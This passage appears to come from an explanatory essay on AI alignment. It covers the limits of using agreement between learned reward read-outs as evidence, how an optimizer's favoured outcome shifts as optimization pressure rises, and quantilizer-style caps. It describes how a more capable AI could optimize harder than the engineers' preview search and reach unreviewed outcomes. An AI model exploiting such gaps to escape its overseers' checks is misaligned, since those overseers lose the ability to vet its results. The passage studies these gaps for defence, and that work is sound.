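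But agreement doesn't prove that a rating is correct. Networks that learned from the same labels can make the same mistakes, as the image classifiers and reward models did. Reddy and colleagues added the search for unfamiliar trajectories partly because disagreement is a poor guide early in training. If all the read-outs had learned what people would believe, they would agree completely about the laughing town. Training on data from different cultures, or with labels from people who had investigated the facts, would make agreement better evidence, although errors common to all the sources would remain.

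Engineers can also check how the favoured state changes as pressure grows. In the example, it changes at λ = 1, 0.75 and 0.5. These changes are a warning even if nobody looks at the towns, because a verdict on the short-week town wouldn't apply to what a stronger optimizer would build. A favoured state that stays the same over a wide range is more encouraging, but it could still be bad, the search could be stuck, or the next change could come just beyond the range the engineers tested.

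Engineers could limit the system to levels of optimization pressure at which the reviewers approved of the result, much as a quantilizer limits selection. To do this, they would need to know how hard the system optimizes compared with their search. In Rahtz's experiment, the deployed agent chose the best of only 128 random action sequences at a time, while the search for clips followed the gradient, so the search probably optimized harder than the agent. An AI more capable than the engineers' search program would optimize harder than the search, and could reach towns that never appeared in the preview.
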